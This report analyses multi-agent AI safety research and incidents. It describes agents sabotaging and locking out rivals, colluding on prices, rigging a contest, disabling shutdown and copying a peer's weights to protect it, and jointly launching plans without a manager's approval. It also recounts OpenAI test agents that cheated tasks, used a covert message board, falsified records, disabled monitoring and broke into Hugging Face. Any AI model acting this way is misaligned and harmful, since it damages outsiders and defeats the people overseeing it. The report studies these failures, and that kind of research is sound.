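The causes varied. When agents shared a computing budget, many never acted, especially in larger groups. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents acted in groups of four, but only 10% did in groups of sixteen. In the group orders, someone nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent checked out before the message reached it. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs, while rerunning them without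 this change fixed 46%. Clearer instructions at the clinic raised Opus 5 teams to 95%, above the single agent.

Models from different developers also differed in how they treated other users. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more value overall, so it is unclear which behaviour is better. In a mixed group, owners of agents that don't interfere might lose out to owners of agents that do. The main results cover one model at a time, so they can't show whether this would happen.

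Price is another obstacle. Running 74 of the scenarios once with teams of Opus 5 agents used about 3.4 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Paliskara and colleagues think that most researchers can't yet afford such experiments. They also warn that agents may not have a team lead or shared instructions when they meet without anyone having planned it.

### Conflicting orders on one server

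Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes an experiment in which agents had incompatible orders. Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in real use. In each run, three copies of a Claude model had to rewrite the same program on the same server, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others were there. Anthropic did 120 runs of up to four hours with each model.

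All the models began sabotaging their rivals. Agents disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that kept shutting down competing programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. The models differed mainly in how the conflicts ended. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, in most runs one agent forced the others out or the conflict never ended. The newer Mythos agents could still be aggressive, and in some runs one locked out its rivals before making peace.

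A truce may not serve the users either. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to a performance contest between the three languages. The agent working in Rust, a fast language, looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. When it won, the other agents gave up what their own users had asked for.

Anthropic also placed three to eight agents in a market where all paid the same wholesale price and each had to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic does not name the model or the number of runs, so the experiment shows that such agents can collude but not how often they do.

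In other observations, copies of a model made the same choice. In one project, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code an identical name. When Anthropic asked a group to build something impressive, over half the agents chose one of the same two kinds of program. Identical choices matter more when agents need the same resource. Agents sharing a job queue flooded it with requests, and in one run the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports a clearer case with Anthropic's Haiku model. In one condition, nine agents learned that resource A was working again, and all nine chose it in all 24 runs. A could complete only six jobs, while resource B went unused.

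Two tests measured how well agents judge what others tell them. In one, Anthropic gave each of four agents some facts that the others lacked, so the group could find the right answer only by sharing them. Over 400 runs per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. In the other test, an agent chose routes using four sources, one of which lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

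The remaining experiments had an obvious commercial use. A group of 45 Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum found 266 security flaws in open-source software, using 27 million tokens. Separate agents found 21, using 6.5 million. About half of the 266 were in code that the separate agents had not been told to search, and in the code that both searched, they used a similar number of tokens per flaw. Anthropic also had groups of up to 80 agents build a computer game. All the games were bad, and the older models abandoned most of the changes they proposed.

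Every model Anthropic names in these experiments is a Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that agents meeting in the real world will have more varied backgrounds and presumably won't all be Claudes. Copies of one model might make peace easily because they reason alike, or fight for longer because they choose the same tactics. The 98% for Mythos 5 is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if one of the three agents came from Google or OpenAI.

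### Four developers in one market

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes a pricing experiment in which models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek set prices for four simulated firms in the same market. Some markets used one model for all four firms and others used a mixture. Of the mixed markets, only the one with a different model for each firm was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

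The mix of models also had less predictable effects. In a market of four firms, two firms using GPT were enough to stop prices from settling, whichever models the other two used. When firms used a mixture of the other three models, prices settled as reliably as when they all used the same one. A developer would miss both results if it tested only copies of its own model.

Other differences between agents can also weaken collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient agents, meaning ones that gave weight to future profits, settled on prices about 22% above the competitive level. Pairing a language model with an older kind of learning algorithm prevented lasting coordination, because the older algorithm could not interpret the language model's cooperative pricing. Prices also depended on the number of sellers. They were 36% above the competitive level with three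 patient agents but only 3% above it with five. Anthropic's experiment used identical agents, so it may overstate how likely collusion is in a market with many sellers and several developers.

### When one agent checks another

Companies increasingly use one agent to check another's work, and the two may come from different developers. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested what eight models do when an honest check would get another model shut down. The models came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and three Chinese developers.

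*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026, in Fortune) describes an experiment in which a "critic" model at a fictional company had to grade a peer model or manage a server that held the peer's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In one scenario, the peer had clearly failed a test, and a failing grade meant shutdown. In another, the critic could edit the file that controlled the shutdown. Nobody asked the critic to protect the peer, and it only had records of how well the two had worked together.

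Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a peer with a good record in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights to another server in up to 97% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 more often refused the task openly and called the shutdown unethical. Gemini 3 Pro also disabled its own shutdown in 31% of trials when a peer was present, compared with 1% when there was none. In a separate experiment, *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* found a similar increase for OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 1% to 43%.

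Critics mostly disputed what the results meant. In Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders*, John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai said he was not surprised, because models learn from human writing and people tend to protect each other. Others suspected that the models had recognised the test as artificial. Yujin Potter replied that the term "peer-preservation" described only an outcome, not a motive. According to Kahn, researchers at Google DeepMind had found that models seldom resisted their own shutdown unless the prompt stressed the importance of their goal. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley and Santa Cruz study, said her team's prompts contained no such language.

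*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication posted on LessWrong that covered five of the models, supports the direction of the effect but not its size. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash, the source of the 99.7% figure, differed by more than 20. Potter's team also got different results when they ran that model again, possibly because Google had changed it. When the replication replaced the peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad grade, four models protected the human about as much as the AI. The models therefore seem to be lenient towards anyone who would suffer from a bad grade, which makes them poor inspectors but doesn't show that AIs are loyal to one another.

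The study compared several developers' models without having them interact. The peer existed only as files and records, so each run needed only one working model. This helps explain how a university team could afford the study.

### Accepting correction alone but not together

Human oversight of a group of agents can also fail even when each agent would accept it if it were acting alone. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. An earlier mathematical model, the off-switch game, gives one reason an agent might be corrigible. If the agent is unsure whether its plan will help or harm, it gains by waiting for a person who knows more and can stop a bad plan. But people make mistakes, which gives the agent a reason not to wait.

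Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, worked out exactly when the agent waits. Suppose its estimate of the plan's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and β measures how error-prone the person is. The agent waits if

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

Otherwise it is confident enough to go ahead, or to drop the plan, without asking.

In the example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one manager can stop both. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. With σ² and β both equal to 1, the limit is 0.5, so each agent would wait if it were alone. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the total return is 0.4 times the first campaign's value plus 0.6 times the second's. Each cell of the table shows what the first agent expects, then the second.

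| | Second launches | Second waits | Second cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| First launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| First waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| First cancels | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If both agents wait, the first can do slightly better by launching (0.41 rather than 0.39). The second then does better by launching too (0.10 rather than 0.03). After that, neither gains by changing its choice, so both campaigns go ahead without the manager's approval. Each agent launches because, if it waited, the manager could run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money.

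Once the second campaign is running, the first agent compares running both campaigns with running only the second. The difference is 0.4 times the first campaign's value minus 0.4 times the second's, which has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. By the same formula, the limit falls to 0.16, so the agent no longer waits.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that the problem disappears when the values of the agents' plans simply add up. In that case, agents that accept correction separately also accept it together, however many there are. Even a small departure from simple addition can break this result. The example's figure of 0.48 is only just under the limit of 0.5, but the researchers say they found the same failure with many other ways of combining the plans. They assume that the agents choose at the same moment and can't communicate, and either assumption could matter. They also assume a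 single human overseer, leaving agents with different principals, which they expect to be harder to control, to future work.

### What developers test, and what one pays others to study

Little of this research had reached developers' published tests by August 2026. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written that month after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, found only two exceptions in system cards. These were Vending Bench Arena, in which models run competing businesses, and some basic tests of what groups of agents can do, in the card for Anthropic's Opus 5. Anderson works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on this subject and so benefits if people see a gap, but anyone can check the finding because system cards are public.

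Vending Bench Arena also shows what a developer can gain from such tests. Claude lied to others in the simulation, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic blamed training meant to make the model better at business and harder for hostile agents to exploit, and the behaviour disappeared when it left that training out of Opus 4.8. The test had revealed a fault in Anthropic's own product that it could fix by itself. A developer would not get this benefit from studying a harm that arises only between two companies' agents.

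Some money for that kind of harm had come two months earlier. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced up to $10 million for outside researchers. The other funders were Schmidt Sciences, which is a philanthropic organisation, the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google's charitable arm Google.org, and the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which has its own programme on trust between agents. The call had four priorities:

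- building realistic test environments, such as simulated marketplaces and work that involves several organisations
- finding out how groups of agents behave, including when new abilities appear and how networks of agents fail
- testing the systems that agents will use to prove their identity, build a reputation and make binding commitments
- developing ways to monitor large numbers of agents in use and to limit the harm they do together.

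Under the Cooperative AI Foundation's funding call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, researchers could apply for up to $300,000 for exploratory work, or between $300,000 and $1 million for more ambitious projects, over one or two years. The total funding would cover ten grants of $1 million. Companies could join a project but not lead one. Applications closed on 8 August, and the funders planned to announce their decisions in the autumn.

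One criterion, "philanthropic fit", was whether a failure of markets, coordination or incentives made commercial interests unlikely to solve the problem. A project that a developer would pay for anyway was supposed to score badly.

The call can be read as an admission that the gap exists, since Google DeepMind put its name to a document saying that market forces are expected to leave some of these problems unsolved. The announcement also echoes one reason the company's researchers gave in 2025 for leaving such problems out of their own safety agenda: "No single lab can solve multi-agent safety alone."

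But the call is also some evidence against the argument from incentives, because a developer helped pay for the research. It refutes the strongest version of the argument, in which developers never spend money on questions outside their own products. It is weaker evidence against the version in the first section, in which a developer will rarely pay for such a study alone but may gain from one if others share the cost. Five funders shared the cost here, and only one of them was a developer. Google DeepMind announced a joint total without saying how much each funder would give, so its own share could be small.

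Google DeepMind's call is weak evidence of the company's motives, because it was good publicity and there has been only one so far. The company was also the developer most likely to issue such a call, since it already had a team working on multi-agent research. A second round with contributions from Anthropic and OpenAI would be harder to attribute to one company's history.

The call is more evidence for the gap than against it. Grants also can't supply the usage logs and incident reports that would show how agents already behave with other companies' agents, because only developers hold them. Developers could do some of the research now without sharing this data. The pricing experiment used the cheapest version of each of four developers' models, and any developer could buy the same access, run similar tests and report the results in its next system card.

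## Harm to another company: the Hugging Face break-in of 2026

Most of the harms described so far would be hard to blame on any one company. The clearest exception came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. Hugging Face had no part in the test the agents were taking, and the two companies traced the attack to OpenAI within about ten days. If the risk of being sued gives developers a reason to study harm to outsiders, that reason should be strongest in a case like this.

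### From a missing file to a break-in

The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the most a model could do. Each agent worked in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet and from other agents. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

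In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces the trouble back to May. An agent in training lacked a file it needed, so it left a note asking for the file in an internal service that many agents shared. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. OpenAI then missed several warnings:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission.
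- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 5 July, after the shared service had crashed, staff found that agents had taken control of it. They rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

The agents had a new board by 8 July. They got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July by using login details that people had left exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, and they copied private code and data over the next two days. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. On 20 July the companies found that login details recovered from OpenAI's agents matched ones stolen from Hugging Face, and OpenAI announced its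 role on 21 July.

OpenAI let in investigators from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They had already worked out how to get the right answers by cheating, but they believed that an automated scorer would check their methods. They seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built the check that the agents were trying to defeat.

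### What each investigator asked

Of the questions in the table, OpenAI's testing had covered only the first before the attack.

| Question | Who took it up | When |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model find and exploit weaknesses in software? | OpenAI | Before the attack |
| How did the intruder get in, and what did it reach? | Hugging Face, later with OpenAI | During and after |
| What did the agents do, why, and did they cooperate or hide it? | METR and Redwood, OpenAI | After |
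| How likely is a model to break into systems outside its task? | OpenAI | After |
| How did training produce this behaviour? | OpenAI | After |
| Did OpenAI take enough care? | State attorneys general | After |

A model that can break into a computer may not do so unless someone asks. OpenAI built a test for unprompted break-ins only after the attack. It found that a model's tendency to attempt them could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers get. The danger was therefore lower for customers and greatest inside the company, where OpenAI ran models without those protections. OpenAI had monitored its models' reasoning before, but mainly when its own staff used them for coding. It says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

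Incentives explain only part of this. An experimental model has no customers to complain about it, and Hugging Face was a bystander. But the agents had also attacked OpenAI's own systems, so the company had a selfish reason to study the problem in June and still did not. Its staff may have failed to imagine what the agents would do next.

METR and Redwood agreed on seven questions with OpenAI. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment and cooperation. OpenAI added the seventh, whether ExploitGym itself had contributed. It probably had. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

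According to The Decoder, METR had called for a wider investigation that would also examine whether particular training runs had caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. The agreement with OpenAI left out both questions. OpenAI studied the first itself, but no outsider has checked its results. It found that cheating and probing of the surrounding systems had increased during training because the model sometimes earned rewards for them.

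Hugging Face had the most practical questions because it had to remove an intruder. According to Fortune (2026), it published a 23-page report to which OpenAI contributed.

### What the outsiders could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They received about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and thought, received the contents of the message board, and questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the experimental model, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, so the investigation did not cover the activity in May or the agents' later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report and limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing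 that mattered to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models because the records were far too long for people to read. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and they acknowledge they can't rule out that it misled them.

METR's investigators also disclose a non-financial conflict of interest, one that any investigator who needs a company's invitation will have. METR depends on good relations with developers, and the investigators worried that a harsh report might stop other companies from inviting outsiders in. They write that this worry influenced judgement calls in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions.

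OpenAI also hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to help its lawyers and check its main findings. State officials did not need OpenAI's permission to investigate. On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information. California served one in September that also covered other security incidents.

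### What California has to show

California sued OpenAI on 16 November in a state court in San Francisco, making two claims. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) cites a BBC report that the suit appears to be the first by an American state over the incident.

The first is public nuisance, which under California law is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as safety, that affects a considerable number of people. Damage to one company is probably not enough. That helps explain why the state also warns of agents interfering with power grids, hospitals and banks, and alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*).

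The second claim is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. One way for the state to win is to show that OpenAI's statements about safety were likely to mislead people. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight.

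The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", and much of the evidence for this is in OpenAI's own report. The best example is that, at the time of the 27 June alert, staff knew agents were using a message board and let the run continue. OpenAI also concedes in the report that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. In OpenAI's favour, the agents used previously unknown software flaws, and the company says the attack resulted from a rare combination of events. It also objects that the state has singled it out for a problem that every major developer has found. That may help show that OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors, but it makes the problem harder to call unforeseeable.

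Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state also cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents had disabled the company's monitoring, and an OpenAI paper that found more capable models are harder to supervise. Wagner described how a chemical maker's own research could be used against it in the same way.

### How a win or a loss would change the incentives

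In the formula from the first section, OpenAI's share of this harm is close to 1, so the liability term depends mainly on the chance that it has to pay. Suppose a $10 million study would prevent $50 million of harm to another company. If the developer has a one in ten chance of paying, the study saves it $5 million in expected liability and is a bad investment. If a victory for California raised that chance to one half, the study would save $25 million and be worth paying for.

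The state wants civil penalties, a court order to change OpenAI's practices, and any profits from the practices it objects to, but it is not asking for compensation for Hugging Face. The penalties and profits could come to much more or much less than the harm. The court order may matter most, because it could require OpenAI to test for this danger.

A win could also discourage research if published studies decided the case, because developers' lawyers might then advise them to publish less or not to study the question at all. If the judge relied mainly on ignored alerts, developers would learn to act on alerts.

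If the suit failed, the effect would depend on the court's reason. If the court decided that the attack harmed one company and not the public, little would change, since victims could still sue over their own losses. A ruling that OpenAI could not have foreseen the attack would be worse for research, because a developer would then be safer from lawsuits if it had never measured its models' tendency to break into other systems.

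Under a California law in force since January 2026, a defendant cannot argue that its AI caused the harm autonomously, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, relied on this law when it sued OpenAI in September under the state's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

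OpenAI also changed its behaviour before any court had ruled. In August it said it would develop models more slowly while it overhauled its research systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), which notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bad publicity and the risk to its own systems may have been enough to prompt this, so it will be hard to tell how much of any later research on third-party harm is due to the lawsuit.

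### The Medicare breach

Victims also have to know what happened before they can hold a company liable. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age, an Australian technology publication, reported in November that the government had not heard about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

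Hugging Face had discovered the intruder itself, and its records helped OpenAI recognise that OpenAI's own agents had carried out the attack. In the Australian case, the government did not know for about three months that there was anything to investigate, so during that time it could not have sued, complained or investigated.

### If the agents had come from three developers

In the attack on Hugging Face, one agent found the exposed login details, and others worked out how to use them and coordinated the rest of the attack. Agents from three different developers could plausibly meet on a public website and divide the work in the same way. Anderson notes that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

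The investigation would have been much harder if three developers had been involved. Wijk and colleagues reconstructed the attack by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them, which was possible because OpenAI held nearly all the records. Three developers would each have held part of the records, and investigators would have needed an access agreement with each one. Hugging Face might have seen traces of only the company whose systems the agents attacked from. The warning signs would also have been split among the developers. If one had seen the message board, another the forbidden internet access and the third the takeover of a shared service, each could have argued more convincingly that it had no reason to expect an attack.

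In California, several wrongdoers who together cause a single injury can each owe the victim the whole financial loss, and then divide it among themselves. One of three developers might therefore be liable to the victim for more than a third of the loss. But the victim would first have to prove that each developer was at fault and that its agents contributed. Each developer could also try to blame the other two, since the law that stops a company from blaming its AI would not prevent that.

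A suit that four nonprofits filed on 12 November names five developers, but the court would not have to divide the cost of a single harm among them. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists separate incidents, including the Australian breach and a false report to the Philadelphia police, and asks for a court order instead of damages.

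In one simulation, results depended heavily on how records were kept and who controlled them. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes a simulated town in which agents could steal, attack each other and report crimes. When victims could file a report from anywhere, 92% of reports were proved with a signed record of every action, compared with 42% with witnesses alone. In another experiment, the agents belonged to three organisations, one of which ran the town and cheated. It allowed 71 crimes by its own agents, upheld none of the 42 complaints against them, and upheld all 55 of its false reports against innocent agents. When every organisation could check a shared record itself, the same cheating led to no crimes and no false convictions in ten runs.

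The researchers helped design the record system they tested, and all the agents used versions of one model, Grok. The agents had no way to attack the record. OpenAI's agents did try to falsify their records, and Wijk and colleagues found faked entries, all of them small tests, in about 7% of the records they examined. A record shared by three developers would have to withstand tampering by the agents as well as by the companies.

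## Many AI systems making the same mistake

The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated through a message board. AI systems can also fail together without any contact. If they share a model, training data or methods, many of them may make the same error at once. Researchers call this correlated failure.

Suppose 20 banks use AI to screen loan applications, and each system wrongly turns down 5% of the people who would repay. If the systems make mistakes independently, a creditworthy person turned down by one bank can almost certainly borrow from another. If they all make the same mistakes, one creditworthy person in twenty can't borrow from any of the banks. Each bank would measure an error rate of 5% in both cases.

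A bank that tests only its own system therefore can't tell which case it is in, because it doesn't know whom the other banks turned down. The system's developer can't tell either, at least if competitors supply the other banks.

### Why a second opinion may add little

One common safeguard is to check twice. A bank might run each payment past two fraud detectors, for example, and hope that one catches what the other misses. Let p be the probability that a checker misses a fault, and suppose it is the same for both. Let c be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always miss the same faults. The probability that both miss a fault is

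p² + c·p(1 − p)

If two checkers each miss 5% of faults and their misses are independent, both miss the same fault 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of the time. If the correlation between their misses is 0.6, that rate rises by 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 2.85 percentage points, to 3.1%, about twelve times as high.

| Correlation (c) | Faults that both miss | Chance that one checker catches a fault the other missed |
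|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 76% |
| 0.6 | 3.1% | 38% |
| 1 | 5% | 0% |

A less accurate checker can therefore be the better one to buy. If two independent checkers each miss 10% of faults, together they miss only 1%, a third of what the pair with a correlation of 0.6 misses.

A bank that owns both checkers can estimate c by running them on the same set of known faults. It can't get c from the vendors' advertised error rates, because each vendor measures only p for its own product. An employer that wants to know whether its rivals reject the same applicants can't run this test, because it has no access to their systems.

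### Algorithmic monoculture

A monoculture is a field planted with a single crop, so one disease can destroy all of it. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Cornell computer scientists Kleinberg and Raghavan applied the idea to decision-makers who all rely on the same algorithm.

Kleinberg and Raghavan modeled two firms that each hire one person, choosing in random order. Each firm can use its own human ranking of the candidates or a more accurate algorithm that is available to both. If both use the algorithm, they work from the same list, so both pass over a good candidate whom it ranks too low. With human rankings, the firm that chooses second makes its own assessment of the remaining candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under certain conditions, each firm does best to use the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people on average if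 neither used it. This loss occurs in ordinary conditions, whereas earlier writers had mostly worried about sudden shocks.

The loss was small in the examples, at about 4% with three candidates and two firms, and about 0.2% in a case with three firms. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing the algorithm did no harm.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) takes the share of people whom every algorithm judging them fails, and divides it by the share expected if the algorithms erred independently. If two algorithms each fail 10% of people, they should both fail the same person 1% of the time by chance. If they actually do so 3% of the time, the ratio is 3.

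In tests on credit and census data, systems trained on the same examples generally had a higher ratio than systems trained on separate samples from the same source. The two groups' average accuracy was almost identical, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the difference. Building systems on a shared model had mixed effects. Image classifiers built on one large shared model had fewer failures in common than classifiers trained from scratch on the same small set of photographs.

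Bommasani and colleagues also explained why companies may not address the problem. Nobody can attribute it to a single organisation, and one organisation can't always fix it alone. In the formula from the first section, both s and a are small.

### How often language models err alike

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking among the wrong answers at random would have given 33%. The 60% doesn't account for how often both models are wrong, so it isn't the c in the formula.

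In another of their tests, 20 models scored 1,800 résumé-job pairs, and the researchers compared some of the scores with human ratings. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. The true figure may be lower, because an unusual human rating makes both models look wrong in the same direction.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found even higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

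Shared mistakes are easier to identify in software, because a program either passes a test or fails it. Engineers sometimes have several teams write the same program separately, then take a vote among the outputs, which works only if the versions fail on different inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tested 48 versions of a program, written by AI agents using various models and three programming languages. It found 429 cases of versions failing together, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. A few kinds of bug caused most of these shared failures. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that voting among five versions gave only 44% of the improvement expected from independent versions, and less than 30% when one model wrote all five.

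*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues that all such figures depend on what researchers mean by independent. Suppose one fault in ten is hard to spot, and each checker misses half of the hard faults and none of the others. Each then misses 5% of all faults. Even if the checkers have nothing else in common, both miss the same 2.5% of faults, which gives a correlation of 0.47 between their misses. One researcher would call this monoculture, while another would adjust for difficulty and call the checkers independent. The same number of faults gets past the bank either way, but the distinction matters if the bank is thinking of changing supplier, because the hard faults would be hard for a new supplier's checker too.

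### When one model checks another

Developers increasingly use models to grade, train and supervise other models. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of a more capable Llama model's. Kim and colleagues found that this happens because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer.

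Adding more judges of the same kind helps little. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies of one model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. Together, the copies were right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than a single copy.

Anderson argues that the model monitoring an agent should come from a different family, and notes that this is unusual. A developer that followed this advice might have to buy a competitor's model and send it internal records, which is probably one reason the practice is rare. Even the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied on one of the models that had taken part in it.

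*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) describes a way to choose checkers that takes little computation. Tieman and Markou, of the Australian National University and Moiré Research, collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended questions and measured how much better a compression program could shrink two models' answers together than apart. Pairs whose answers gained less from being compressed together also shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. When teams of five models answered by majority vote, teams chosen this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other equally capable teams. The gain is modest. The tests had short, fixed answers, so the method may not work for agents on long tasks.

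### Where the similarity comes from

Most large models learn from much the same public internet text, and developers then adjust them with similar methods to suit human raters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* lists both, along with a common basic design, as likely causes of shared mistakes. Some developers also train models on the answers of other models, which can pass on mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that a model gained more from such training when the model it learned from made different mistakes, so the practice works less well as models become more alike.

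AI models do seem to be growing more alike. Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that the mistakes of more accurate models overlapped more. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern. The reason is still unclear. Goel and colleagues ruled out only the simplest explanation, that capable models fail mainly on the hardest questions.

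Buying models from two companies gives some protection against shared mistakes, but customers can't always tell whether the models are related. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

Many organisations also depend on the same few suppliers. By May 2023 more than 60 of the 100 largest American companies used hiring algorithms from one vendor, HireVue. Many AI services run on computers owned by Amazon, Microsoft or Google, so a fault at one of them can stop many services at once. A failure of this kind, though not one involving AI, happened in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines,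 hospitals and banks around the world. People notice an outage within minutes and know whom to blame, but many systems could turn down the same person without anyone noticing.

### Four million job applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) documents a real case of this. The researchers, from Stanford, Chapman and Northeastern universities, obtained records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that scored applicants on how they played a set of online games. The company used 555 models for 1,746 jobs, and 42 of the models served more than one employer. It also reused an applicant's game results for 330 days.

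Of the people who applied for ten jobs, 4% received no recommendations from pymetrics. However many jobs people applied for, rejection from all of them was more common than expected by chance. The researchers then examined an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The rejections in that experiment were consistent with each employer deciding independently. The two sets of jobs differed in several ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

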